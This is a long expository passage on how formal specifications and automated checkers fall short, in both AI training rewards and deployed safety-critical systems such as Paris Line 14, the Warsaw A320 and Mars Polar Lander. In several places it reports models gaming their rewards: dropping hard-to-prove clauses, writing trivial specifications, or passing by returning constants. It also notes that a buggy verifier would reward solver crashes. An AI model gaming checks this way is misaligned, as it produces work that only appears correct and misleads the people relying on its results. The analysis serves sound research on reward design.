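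A simulation that pulls on the bracket's end faces would not reveal the missing hole. The result might even improve, because a solid leg is usually stiffer than one with a hole in it. To catch the error, the simulation would have to apply the load through the bolts.

### Amplifiers and circuit boards

Analogue circuits have a longer tradition of simulation. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SLIC*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to adjust the component sizes of amplifiers. The model changes some values, sees the simulated result and tries again, up to eight times. The targets cover gain (amplification), bandwidth, power consumption and phase margin, a measure of stability. In simplified form, the reward for each attempt is

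| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No usable measurement | −0.1 |
| Some targets missed | Average of the four scores, kept below 1 |
| All targets met within 5% | 1 + 0.5 × average margin |

An amplifier with 80% of the required gain and half the required bandwidth, but acceptable power and phase margin, would score (0.8 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.825. Without another rule, a circuit that amplified nothing could still earn credit for using little power. The reward therefore gives no credit for power, bandwidth or phase margin unless the circuit amplifies.

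Success on familiar circuit layouts rose from 26.5% after supervised training to 87.1%, close to the 90.6% that OpenAI's much larger GPT-6 Astra achieved. Success on new layouts reached 70.6%. Removing the rules against useless circuits lowered these rates to 82.8% and 63.6%.

The training used simplified public models of transistors. When Xu and colleagues switched to models from the chip manufacturer TSMC, the success rate fell to 55.8% on familiar layouts and 49.9% on new ones. They had set the targets with the public models, so some may be harder or impossible to meet with TSMC's transistors. Either way, a pass in the original simulator is much weaker evidence about a circuit that TSMC would manufacture.

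Circuit boards come with ready-made rules. A board needs copper traces that connect the right components without coming too close to each other. In Song, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *PCBWorld*, the free design program KiCad runs 38 design-rule checks, and the score of a board is

Φ = −(penalty for violations + *a* × trace length + *b* × number of layer changes)

The reward is the finished board's score minus the score of the same board without traces. Completing a board raises its score, so missing connections evidently count as violations.

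The team trained a small neural network, not a language model, on synthetic boards. Counting the best of five attempts, the network completed 86% of 99 small real boards without violations, compared with 80% for Freerouting, an established rule-based program. On ten medium-sized boards, the figures were 45% for the network and 78% for Freerouting. The checks take the list of connections as given, so a board can pass even if the listed circuit does not work. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026) therefore includes separate electrical-rule and circuit-behaviour checks before board design begins.

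There are fewer examples of checkers used as training rewards for building design. *Vibe Building* (2026) surveys work in which language models write structural simulations or use a solver's feedback to repair designs. The reinforcement learning it mentions for building codes trains systems to check designs rather than produce them.

### Is representation the bottleneck?

These projects support part of Song's argument, because all of them work with designs that software can run or check, and the CAD and amplifier models write text. But they also show that physical engineering has already begun to use such rewards, and that the rewards can be based on geometry. CAD-Coder used a geometric reward more than a year before Song's paper.

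A format that software can check is also not enough. The two versions of Cui and colleagues' reward used the same programming language and simulator, yet one nearly doubled the success rate and the other lowered it. KiCad's board files are plain text that software can check, but GPT-5.4 completed only 2% of the small boards in *PCBWorld* when it wrote the traces directly into these files. It completed 19% when it planned all its routing commands in advance, and 65% when it saw the result of each command. GPT-5.4 received no training in these tests, so they show the value of suitable commands and feedback, not of a training reward.

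Song predicts that AI agents given feedback from the rules will commit fewer violations than agents given only a task description. That result would show that feedback helps, but not that the old format was the main obstacle. A fairer test would train the same model twice on the same requirements, once with checks on ADL declarations and once with checks on geometry.

Cui and colleagues' invented loads point to a separate shortage of information about the requirements each part must meet. ADL could record that a bracket must hold a 20-kilogram shelf on four bolts, and a simulator could then test whether the bracket does so. Converting an existing CAD file to ADL would not supply those facts, because the file doesn't contain them, so an engineer would still have to provide them for each part.

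## What counts as a complete specification

An engineer who lists the requirements for a bracket, a circuit or a program also has to decide when the list is complete. If the list is too short, a model can pass without doing the job, as when Tan's model answered a problem about packing cowbells by always returning 0. But a badly chosen requirement can rule out designs that work, so a longer list is not always better.

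### Behaviour that a specification allows

One way to make completeness precise is to treat a specification as a set. Each behaviour of a program is a pair (*x*, *y*), where *x* is an input and *y* is the output. Let *S* contain the pairs that the specification allows, and let *I* contain the pairs that the people who commissioned the program would accept. If *S* and *I* are the same, the specification matches the intent. Otherwise it has at least one of two faults:

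- Some pairs are in *S* but not in *I*. The specification permits wrong behaviour, so a wrong program may pass.
- Some pairs are in *I* but not in *S*. The specification forbids right behaviour, so a right program may fail.

Suppose a program should return the maximum of a list of whole numbers. For the list [5, 3, 7], the only right answer is 7. Three possible postconditions allow the following outputs:

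| Postcondition | Outputs allowed for [5, 3, 7] | A wrong output it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The result is zero or more | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | 0 |
| The result is at least as large as every element | 7, 8, 9, … | 100 |
| The result is at least as large as every element and is itself in the list | 7 | None |

A program that sums the elements would return 15 here, which satisfies the middle postcondition. Requiring only that the result be in the list would not be enough either, because that would allow 5 and 3.

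A small change in wording can instead make a specification too strict. "The result is an element larger than all the others" works for [5, 3, 7] but not for [7, 3, 7], where neither 7 is larger than the other. No output satisfies it for the second list, so every correct program fails. This fault is easier to notice than a specification that permits too much, because a program that engineers already trust will fail the check.

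A specification places no limit on the output when the input doesn't meet its precondition. With the precondition "the list is not empty", for example, the maximum program can return anything for an empty list. If no input meets the precondition, every program satisfies the specification.

A specification can match the intent and still allow more than one output. If the task is to return the position of a maximum in [7, 3, 7], counting from 0, both 0 and 2 are right, and the specification should allow both. Silva and colleagues found that 85% of the Dafny specifications they examined allow several outputs for some input, but this does not mean that 85% are faulty.

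Researchers use "sound" and "complete" in different ways. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a specification with an existing program instead of with the intent. It calls a specification sound if it allows everything the program does, and complete if it allows nothing else. A successful Dafny proof establishes only soundness in this sense. If a program that should return the maximum returns the last element by mistake, the specification "the result is the last element" is both sound and complete. *Re:Form* applies the same words to Dafny itself, which it calls sound because it never accepts an invalid specification, and incomplete because it sometimes fails to prove a valid one.

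### Complete property sets for circuits

Chip engineers have a stricter definition. They describe a circuit with a set of properties about its signals over time, and call the set complete if any two designs that satisfy it produce the same outputs at every clock tick when given the same inputs.

The counter that runs from 0 to 9 needs three properties:

1. If reset is on at a clock tick, `q` becomes 0.
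2. If reset is off and `q` is below 9, `q` goes up by one.
3. If reset is off and `q` is 9, `q` becomes 0.

Without property 3, the set is incomplete, because one design could go from 9 to 0 and another from 9 to 10. A checker can find this gap before anyone has built a counter. It models two unknown circuits that receive the same inputs and satisfy the properties, then searches for a situation in which their outputs differ, and here it would report `q` = 9.

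Adding property 3 makes the specification complete. A reset sets both circuits to 0, and whenever they hold the same number, exactly one property determines the next number for both. The two circuits therefore agree at every tick after the first reset.

A complete set of properties shows that the engineers haven't forgotten a case. It can also replace a reference design, since every circuit that satisfies it behaves the same way. This would help with new circuits, for which no reference exists. None of the Verilog projects described earlier trained a model on a complete set. Writing one takes a lot of work because the properties have to determine every output.

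A complete set of properties can still fail to match the intent. Suppose the engineers misread the request and replaced property 3 with two others, one requiring 10 to follow 9 and the other requiring 0 to follow 10. The new set is just as complete, but every design that satisfies it counts to 10. A contradictory set also meets the definition, because no design satisfies it, so there are no two satisfying designs that differ. Engineers therefore also need at least one design that satisfies the set.

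The definition can also demand too much. A circuit might have a data output that matters only while another signal, `valid`, is on. Two good designs may output different data while `valid` is off, and forcing them to agree would rule one out for no reason. Engineers have to state which outputs matter and when, which is again a judgement about intent.

### Testing a specification for gaps

Few programs have specifications that pin down every output, so researchers often look for gaps by trying examples.

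Mutation testing makes a small change to a correct program and checks whether the changed program still meets the specification. Earlier sections described this test for circuit testbenches and *SWE-Proof*, and Huang and colleagues mention MutDafny, a tool that applies it to Dafny. For example, a typical program for finding the maximum of a list goes through the list and replaces its current answer whenever it finds an element at least as large. Changing "at least as large" to "at most as large" makes the program return the minimum. If the specification requires only a result of zero or more, the changed program still meets it for lists without negative numbers, which shows that the specification is incomplete.

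Mutation results need some interpretation. Changing "at least as large" to "larger" doesn't change the answer, because it only affects whether a number is replaced with an equal one, so no specification of the output could or should detect it. The verifier may also reject a mutated program because loop invariants that held for the original program are false for the new one, even if the new one still satisfies the postcondition. Such a rejection makes a weak specification look stronger than it is.

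A negative test keeps the program unchanged and replaces its output with a wrong one. For example, it pairs the input [5, 3, 7] with the output 100 and evaluates the specification on that pair. A good specification should reject the pair. The test needs no proof and usually takes little time, but it covers only one pair, and somebody has to know that the output is wrong.

A vacuity check looks for properties that hold only because their condition never arises. For example, "whenever the door is open, the lift stays down" is true of any model in which the door never opens. To detect this, the checker can replace the second half of the property with a statement that is always false. If "whenever the door is open, 1 = 2" also holds, then the door never opens and the original property tested nothing. For a program, the equivalent check tries to prove a false statement from the preconditions alone.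 If the proof succeeds, no input meets the preconditions.

*ESBMC-PLC* runs a vacuity check on controller code, but this check removes only the emptiest specifications. For example, "the result is zero or more" passes because a negative result would violate it.

### Rewarding stronger specifications

Some projects train models to write specifications, using tests like these as part of the reward. *Re:Form*, from July 2025, trained Qwen models of five sizes to add preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants to Dafny programs that lacked them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written a reference specification for each program.

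When the reward covered only compiling and verification, the models learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove. For example, one program searches a square grid for a princess, marked "p", and returns her position. The reference specification assumes that the grid contains a "p" and requires the returned position to hold it. The specification from a model trained on the verification reward required only that each coordinate be at least −1 and less than the grid's size, which a program that always returned the top-left corner would satisfy.

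To counter this, the project added a reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. Dafny has to prove two statements:

1. Every input that the reference precondition accepts, the new precondition accepts too.
2. For those inputs, every output that the new postcondition allows, the reference postcondition allows too.

For the maximum program, suppose the reference requires a result at least as large as every element. A specification that also requires the result to be in the list earns the reward, because it allows fewer outputs. A specification that only requires the result to be zero or more does not, because it allows 0 for [5, 3, 7]. A postcondition that is always false would pass the second test but fail ordinary verification, because the program could not satisfy it.

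The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, gave these results on held-out programs. The last column divides the two before it:

| Training | Verified | Verified and at least as strong as the reference | Share of verified specifications that are at least as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 62.9% | 34.2% | 54% |
| Reward for verification | 92.6% | 37.3% | 40% |
| Added reward for strength | 85.9% | 55.3% | 64% |

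The verification reward produced many more proofs, but most of the additional proofs were for specifications weaker than the reference. Rewarding stronger specifications produced somewhat fewer proofs but many more useful specifications. The absolute gains were smaller on 300 harder programs that each combine several functions. Reinforcement learning raised the share of verified specifications from 8.3% to 14.0%, and the share at least as strong as the reference from 4.7% to 7.7%.

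With the added reward, the specification for the princess program also covered grids without a princess, for which the program returns (−1, −1). The paper calls this specification strictly stronger than the reference. As printed, though, its clauses apply only when both coordinates are −1 or neither is, so for a grid with a princess it allows the answer (−1, 3), which the reference forbids.

A reference-based reward also stops improving a specification once it matches the reference. If Claude's reference left a gap, the model could leave the same gap and still earn full credit. Requiring exact equivalence would not fix this, and it can penalise good specifications. ScienceToStartup summarises a 2026 evaluation in which Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in the CLEVER benchmark, while the benchmark's equivalence-based scoring accepted 81.3%.

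In a small follow-up, *Re:Form* tested its trained model on six programs with typical Python bugs. In three cases, the model wrote a specification that described what the code was evidently meant to do, and Dafny rejected the faulty code. An engineer would want this kind of specification, but during training a specification that its program fails to satisfy loses the verification reward, so the reward favours specifications that describe the buggy behaviour.

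### Counting the wrong outputs a specification rejects

Huang and colleagues used a set of negative tests instead of comparing against a reference specification. Their `findItem` example shows why. The program searches a list for a name and returns true or false. The reference specification requires the name to be in the list if the program returns true, but it doesn't restrict when the program can return false, so a program that always returned false would pass.

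A model trained on a reward like that of *Re:Form* added one clause to the reference specification, requiring the answer to be true if the first item matches. The result is stronger than the reference, so it earned full credit, but a program that checks only the first item would satisfy it. The model trained on negative tests specified that the answer is true exactly when some item matches. Of eight wrong answers in the tests, the reference rejected two, the first model's specification rejected five, and the second model's rejected all eight.

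To build the tests, a language model proposes inputs for an existing program, and the program supplies the correct outputs. The model then suggests wrong outputs that a careless specification might allow. Another language model looks for weaknesses that the tests have missed, and the process can repeat. Huang and colleagues produced 58,256 tests for 5,002 programs this way for about $250. They fixed the tests before training, so no learned grader scores the specifications.

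The reward has four parts, each of which depends on success in the one before. A specification earns 0.05 if the program can extract Dafny code from the answer, 0.15 if the code compiles, 0.30 if Dafny verifies it, and up to 0.50 depending on the share of wrong outputs it rejects.

The paper's main example is a maximum program that returns −1 for an empty list. Its four tests pair the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] with the wrong outputs 14 (the sum), 100 and 3, and the empty list with 99. Different specifications would score as follows:

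| Specification | Wrong outputs rejected | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good postconditions, but the proof fails | Not tested | 0.20 |
| For non-empty lists, the result is at least as large as every element | 1 of 4 | 0.625 |
| The result is at least as large as every element and, if the list is not empty, is in it | 3 of 4 | 0.875 |
| As above, and the result is −1 if the list is empty | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

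With verification alone, the last three would have earned the same reward, and GRPO could not have distinguished them.

Verification guards against specifications that are too strict, while negative tests guard against ones that are too permissive. A specification that forbids every output rejects all the negative tests, but no program satisfies it. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing verification from the reward raised the share of wrong outputs rejected from 22.2% to 29.4%, but the share of specifications that verified was below the 1.7% measured before reinforcement learning. Removing the negative tests instead lowered the share of wrong outputs rejected to 19.1%.

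The whole reward is set to zero in two cases. The first is when the model changes the program or uses `assume`, the shortcut that the Berkeley and Amazon audit also forbids. The second is when the specification is trivial, such as a postcondition of `true` or a precondition of `false`. Without the second rule, a trivial specification would score 0.50 and a serious attempt whose proof fails would score 0.20, so the model might learn to write trivial specifications. A nearly trivial postcondition could still score higher than a serious attempt with a failed proof. For example, Dafny can verify "the result is at least −1", which rejects none of the four wrong outputs above.

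Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward by training from the same starting models. The table shows average results per attempt for the version with seven billion parameters, on 232 long programs that it had not trained on:

| Training | Verified | Wrong outputs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 5.4% | 18.2% | 2.9% |
| Reward based on the reference | 7.8% | 17.6% | 3.0% |
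| Reward based on negative tests | 10.4% | 24.3% | 5.9% |

The negative tests also led to more proofs. When one Dafny method calls another, the verifier relies only on the called method's specification. For example, a method that looks up the position of a list's maximum needs a guarantee that the maximum is in the list. If the specification of the method that finds the maximum leaves this out, Dafny cannot verify the calling method, even though both methods are correct.

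Nine out of ten attempts still failed to verify, and the specifications still allowed about three quarters of the wrong outputs. Attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, without this training, verified slightly more often (11.1%), but its specifications rejected fewer wrong outputs (19.6%).

The tests are finite, so a specification can reject all of them and still have gaps. They also require specifications that a computer can run, which excludes some that Dafny can prove but not run. Encoding the tests as proof obligations would remove that restriction, but it took about eight times as long, and computing rewards already accounted for nearly half of the training time.

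A more basic limit is that the tests treat the existing program as correct. If the program has a bug, the tests may label the right answer as wrong. They also treat accidental behaviour as required. For example, a program that returns the position of a maximum might always choose the earliest one. For [7, 3, 7], the tests could then count 2 (the position of the second 7, counting from 0) as a wrong answer, and the reward would favour a specification that forbids it.

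### Proofs of programs that promise little

In the projects just described, the models wrote specifications for existing programs. When a system generates both a program and its specification, the number of successful proofs can be even less informative. Vempaty and colleagues demonstrated this by reproducing an earlier method in which a language model solves Python tasks by first writing them in Dafny. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and recorded what the accepted programs had promised:

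| Benchmark | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs that refer to a separately defined specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

Most of the programs had no postcondition. Dafny still proved that they terminate and do not read outside an array, but not that their answers are right. The original method's prompt probably contributed to the missing postconditions, because its example has none and instead lists expected results for the program to check when it runs.

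The last column comes from an automatic check that takes less than 10 milliseconds and looks for a postcondition that refers to a rule defined in a separate specification file. Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing reference does not prove a specification empty, since a postcondition such as "the result is twice the input" can be complete on its own. A specification can also contain such a reference and still be too weak. In one of their examples, the postcondition refers to a rule named `MaxCorrect` that only requires a result of zero or more, so a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes both Dafny and the check.

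A weak proof is not evidence that a program is wrong. On HumanEval, 92.6% of all attempts passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. Programs with a postcondition passed less often than those without one, by 14 percentage points on HumanEval, but they may have been written for harder problems.

Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires reference to a separate specification. Its verified programs failed hidden tests in 11.5% and 14.8% of cases on two benchmarks. Weak specifications are one likely cause, but faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also contribute.

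On the second benchmark, VeriContest, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues then checked whether each precondition was equivalent to the benchmark's, and whether each postcondition accepted known correct outputs and rejected known wrong ones. Only 535 programs (40.7%) had specifications that passed all these checks. A reward that combined the proof with the hidden tests would have given all 1,316 full credit. This does no harm if people need only the program, but wrong programs might satisfy the same specification.

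### Properties that apply to almost any program

Some requirements apply to nearly all software, such as not crashing and not writing to memory the program has no right to use, so nobody has to write them for each task. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem.

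According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the team automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. A fuzz test tries a sample of inputs, while the proof covers every input up to a size limit. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and the team found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

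EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs limited to 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data into a library, and to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. They apply to a model of the Linux operating system and of RISC-V processors. The same library compiled for another type of processor is a different program and would need its own proof.

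Code outside the proved parts can still fail. The blog kirancodes.me describes such a case in lean-zip, a separate project whose proofs cover compressing and decompressing data. The code that reads the archive file had no proof, and a 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program request that much memory and crash.

A proof that a program never crashes does not show that its answers are right. A program meant to find the largest number in a list could return 0 for [5, 3, 7] and still run without any error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. They violate rules specific to the program, which developers often don't write down.

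An incomplete specification matters more if a general property becomes a training reward. Claude proved properties of libraries that already did useful work. A model rewarded only for writing a new library that never crashes could make every function return immediately, which would satisfy the rule without doing anything useful.

Published standards fall between a general property and a specification written for one task. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data-compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, the public document that defines the zlib format. Engineers had agreed on RFC 1950 long before, and many independent programs depended on it, so it had received far more scrutiny than a specification a model writes for a single exercise.

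### Short statements and very long proofs

The specification of a mathematical proof is the theorem it has to establish, which can be very short. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof, which has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. If the final theorem is stated correctly and the proof checker Lean accepts the proof, the theorem holds, so nobody has to confirm that the intermediate theorems state what anyone intended.

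The formal statement still depends on definitions, such as those of whole numbers and powers, and a mistake in one could change its meaning. But it needs only a few basic definitions, and mathematicians have studied the theorem for more than three centuries. The faulty benchmark statements that Gupta and Joshi discuss had received far less attention.

Mathematics has another advantage over engineering, which is that any valid proof of a theorem establishes its truth equally well, so for that purpose it doesn't matter which one a model finds. Programs that satisfy the same specification may still differ in speed, memory use and any output the specification leaves open. People who run a program depend on all of its behaviour, including the parts that nobody specified.

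Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models suit proof writing because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again, so its mistakes do no damage. A mistaken specification is not rejected in this way. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing the specification, the model of the system and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but an estimate cited in *Re:Form* also suggests that specifications take a lot of work. By that estimate, writing formal specifications for 50 entry-level programs can take two computer scientists about 220 hours.

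## Proved and requirement-conforming control software in service

Trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro have run without drivers since 1998, under control software that engineers proved correct as they built it. People wrote the specifications and code for this system and the others below, so the systems' records show what formal checking achieves and what it misses when no AI model is trained to exploit the checker.

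### A driverless line in Paris

The engineers used the B method, which dates from the late 1980s. A developer first writes an abstract model of what must stay true. For a railway, the model might record which train occupies which section of track, with the invariant that no section holds two trains. An operation that moves a train into a section would have the precondition that the section is free. The developer must then prove that if the invariant holds before the move, it also holds afterwards.

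The developer next adds detail in steps, for example by replacing a mathematical set with an array. Each step adds proof obligations to show that the new version does nothing the previous one forbids. The final version is simple enough for a program to translate into ordinary code.

For line 14, more than 110,000 lines of B became 86,000 lines of Ada, a language common in safety-critical systems. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, reports 27,800 proof obligations. Software proved nearly 92% of them automatically, and people guided the proofs of the other 2,250 or so, which took 7.1 person-months.

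According to CLEARSY, the company that makes the proof tool, testers found no bugs in the Line 14 software after the proof was complete, either in functional and integration tests or on site, and none appeared in the first years of service. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reports that software first developed with B still protects the line after its latest extension. It also quotes a manager at RATP, the operator, who made the slightly weaker claim in April 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time".

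The engineers proved only the functions that mattered for safety, so somebody first had to decide which functions those were and what each had to guarantee. RATP's own team validated the trackside equipment against properties that the software had to satisfy. These properties were probably easier to write because trains on fixed tracks in a closed tunnel encounter fewer unexpected situations than most machines. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (2023), a survey of systems in use, discusses whether such results extend to the wider software industry.

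### Sixteen bugs around three proved systems

Servers that exchange messages over unreliable networks are a harder case. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers so the service survives if one fails. IronFleet's developers used Dafny, while the developers of Verdi and Chapar used the proof assistant Coq.

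The search took more than eight months. The researchers read the code and the specifications, and ran the servers while a test program duplicated network packets, cut disk writes short and returned false errors. They also checked whether a bug in one system, or a known bug in unproved software, appeared in the others. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that links the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
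| Specification | 2 | A repeated request could take effect twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | After the solver crashed, the build tool reported that the program had passed |

None of the bugs was in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, which are notoriously hard to implement. However, one of the 11 occurred in proved code. A Verdi function lists the entries that a lagging server has missed, calling itself once for each entry. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed. The proof covered the contents of the list but assumed unlimited memory.

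IronFleet's specification did not require the server to recognize repeated requests. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, and if the server treats the repeat as new, a request to add one to a counter might add two. IronFleet's code handled repeats correctly, but when the researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, Dafny still accepted the server. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this guarantee.

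The tool bugs would be especially harmful in a training reward. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading Dafny's output after the message that verification had finished without errors, so it missed the next message, which reported that the solver had crashed. Mismatched library files caused the crash that the researchers saw, but running out of memory could have had the same effect. A model trained with this tool could earn full reward for any program that exhausted the solver's memory.

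For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues examined a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. They found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. This supports the value of proof only moderately, because protocol bugs made up about 2% of the 555 reports. Most of the other reports concerned storage and management features, many of which the small prototypes lacked. The researchers warn against comparing the totals.

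### One wheel on the runway at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment, even though its braking software had worked as specified. One crew member and one passenger died.

An A320 slows down with ground spoilers (panels on the wings that destroy lift), thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers or reversers that came on in flight could bring the aircraft down, so the software allowed them only when sensors indicated that it had landed. In the notation of the traffic rules for driving controllers, the two conditions were

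□(spoilers → (left loaded ∧ right loaded) ∨ (left spinning ∧ right spinning))

□(reversers → left loaded ∧ right loaded)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". "Left loaded" means the left main landing gear carries at least 6,300 kilograms, and "left spinning" means its wheels turn at more than 72 knots.

The crew had heard warnings of sudden changes in the wind and added 20 knots to their approach speed. They also banked to the right against an expected crosswind, although by then the wind was blowing largely from behind. The right wheels therefore touched the runway well before the left ones:

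| Seconds after first contact | Event | Distance along runway | Ground speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right main gear touches | 770 m | 170 knots |
| 4 | Pilot selects full reverse thrust | 1,113 m | 164 knots |
| 9 | Left main gear touches | 1,525 m | 154 knots |
| 11 | Spoilers fully extended | 1,680 m | 148 knots |
| 14 | Reversers at full power | 1,900 m | 132 knots |
| 31 | End of runway | 2,800 m | 72 knots |

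The left gear was off the ground for nine seconds, so it could not carry weight or spin its wheels, and neither condition for the spoilers was met. The aircraft travelled about 410 metres between when the pilot selected reverse thrust and when the left gear touched down, which allowed reverse thrust to engage. The crew could not override the lock. The wheel brakes, which had a separate wheel-speed condition, began to work about four seconds after the left gear touched down.

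A model checker would have found no violation of either rule at any point. The rules treat an aircraft rolling along the runway on one main gear as if it were still flying. They also only forbid braking too early. Software that never extended the spoilers would satisfy them, just as the parked car satisfied most of the traffic rules. The missing requirement runs in the other direction:

□(on the runway ∧ braking selected → spoilers extended within two seconds)

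Writing this down would have exposed a problem in the design, because no sensor directly measured whether the aircraft was on the runway. The system inferred it from load and wheel speed, and during those nine seconds the inference was wrong. Accepting a signal from one side would have released the spoilers sooner at Warsaw, but it would also have made a single faulty sensor more likely to release them in the air. Engineers have to weigh those dangers against each other, because a checker can only enforce the rule they choose.

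The software rule was one of several causes. The official investigators mainly blamed the crew for continuing a fast landing, with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, when they could still have climbed away. They listed the design of the braking system as a contributing factor.

### A touchdown signal remembered for a minute

NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander as it descended on 3 December 1999. According to the JPL review board's March 2000 report, *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the lander was probably lost because its software switched off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

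Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the surface. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. The software read every sensor 100 times a second, and took two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. In simplified form, it did the following:

```
every 10 milliseconds, for each leg:
    last := current
    current := sensor reading
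    touched := false              // missing from Mars Polar Lander
    if last and current then touched := true
    if touched and healthy and below_40m then stop engines
```

The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the jolt often produced a false signal lasting between 5 and 33 milliseconds. Any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to cover two readings. Without the missing line, `touched` then stayed true after the signal had ended:

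| Moment | Sensor | Software as flown | With the missing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs unfold at 1,500 m | On for 25 ms | `touched` becomes true | `touched` becomes true |
| Signal ends | Off | `touched` stays true | `touched` returns to false |
| Radar detects 40 m | Off, so judged healthy | Engines stop | Engines keep running |
| Lander reaches the ground | On | Impact at about 22 metres a second | Engines stop |

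The software did include a health check. At 40 metres it rejected any sensor that was on for two readings, because a working sensor should be off at that height. The false signal had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensor that produced it passed the check.

The engineers who wrote the system requirements had included a rule that would have prevented this. It said that use of the sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a height they later raised to 40 metres. The neighbouring requirements all made it into the software requirements document, but this sentence did not. A checker would therefore have received the first of these rules instead of the second:

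- **Software document:** the engines stop only if a healthy sensor has given two touchdown readings in a row.
- **System document:** the engines stop only if a healthy sensor has given two touchdown readings in a row, both of them below the set height.

The flight software satisfies the first rule, which sets no limit on the age of the readings, but violates the second. A model checker that allows any sensor value would have found the violation even if the jolt had not been specified. But allowing any input value concealed the circular wait in the gripper program, which depended on how the plant would respond.

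Several tests nearly exposed the fault. In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but a wiring error kept the sensor signals from reaching it. They corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm the repair, but did not unfold the legs again. Another test simulated a sensor stuck permanently on, which the software handled correctly. An engineer discovered the fault after the loss, while testing the next lander, by pressing a touchdown button too early, letting go, and seeing the engines shut down anyway.

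NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) notes that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for immunity to brief false signals, although engineers knew that the sensors produced them. The board twice had a similar lander unfold its legs in Mars-like conditions, and both trials produced a false signal long enough to stop the engines. But the spacecraft sent no data during its descent, and testimony to Congress, in SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, calls the evidence for an early shutdown compelling but lists other plausible causes, such as the parachute striking the lander.

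### What aviation rules ask of a proof

Following the DO-178 standard is the main route to regulatory approval for aircraft software. The current version, DO-178C, has a supplement, DO-333, that lets proof replace some tests (RTCA, *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*, 2011). Engineers turn the requirements for the whole system into high-level software requirements, then into detailed ones, and finally into code. At each stage they must show that the result complies with the previous stage and that every item traces back to it. This tracing is designed to catch a sentence lost between two documents, as happened on Mars Polar Lander.

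Teams that rely on tests must also measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests have run. Code that no test reaches may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or leftover code. A proof already accounts for every path through the code, so this measurement no longer makes sense, and engineers lose one way of noticing that a requirement is missing. DO-333 asks for four other activities instead, which Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe:

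| Activity | What engineers have to show |
|---|---|
| Cover | Every requirement has a proof, and every assumption behind the proofs is known and justified |
| Complete | The requirements give an output for every input condition, and input conditions for every output |
| Dataflow | No output depends on an input that it should not depend on |
| Extraneous | A review has looked for code that serves no requirement |

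A tool can do part of the completeness check by confirming that the listed cases cover all inputs without overlapping. A person then reviews the result. This check resembles the chip engineers' definition of a complete property set, and in both, a complete set can still contain a wrong answer. The Warsaw rule for the spoilers would pass because it gives a definite answer for all 16 combinations of its four yes-or-no conditions, but its answer for the combination that occurred was wrong for a landing on one main gear.

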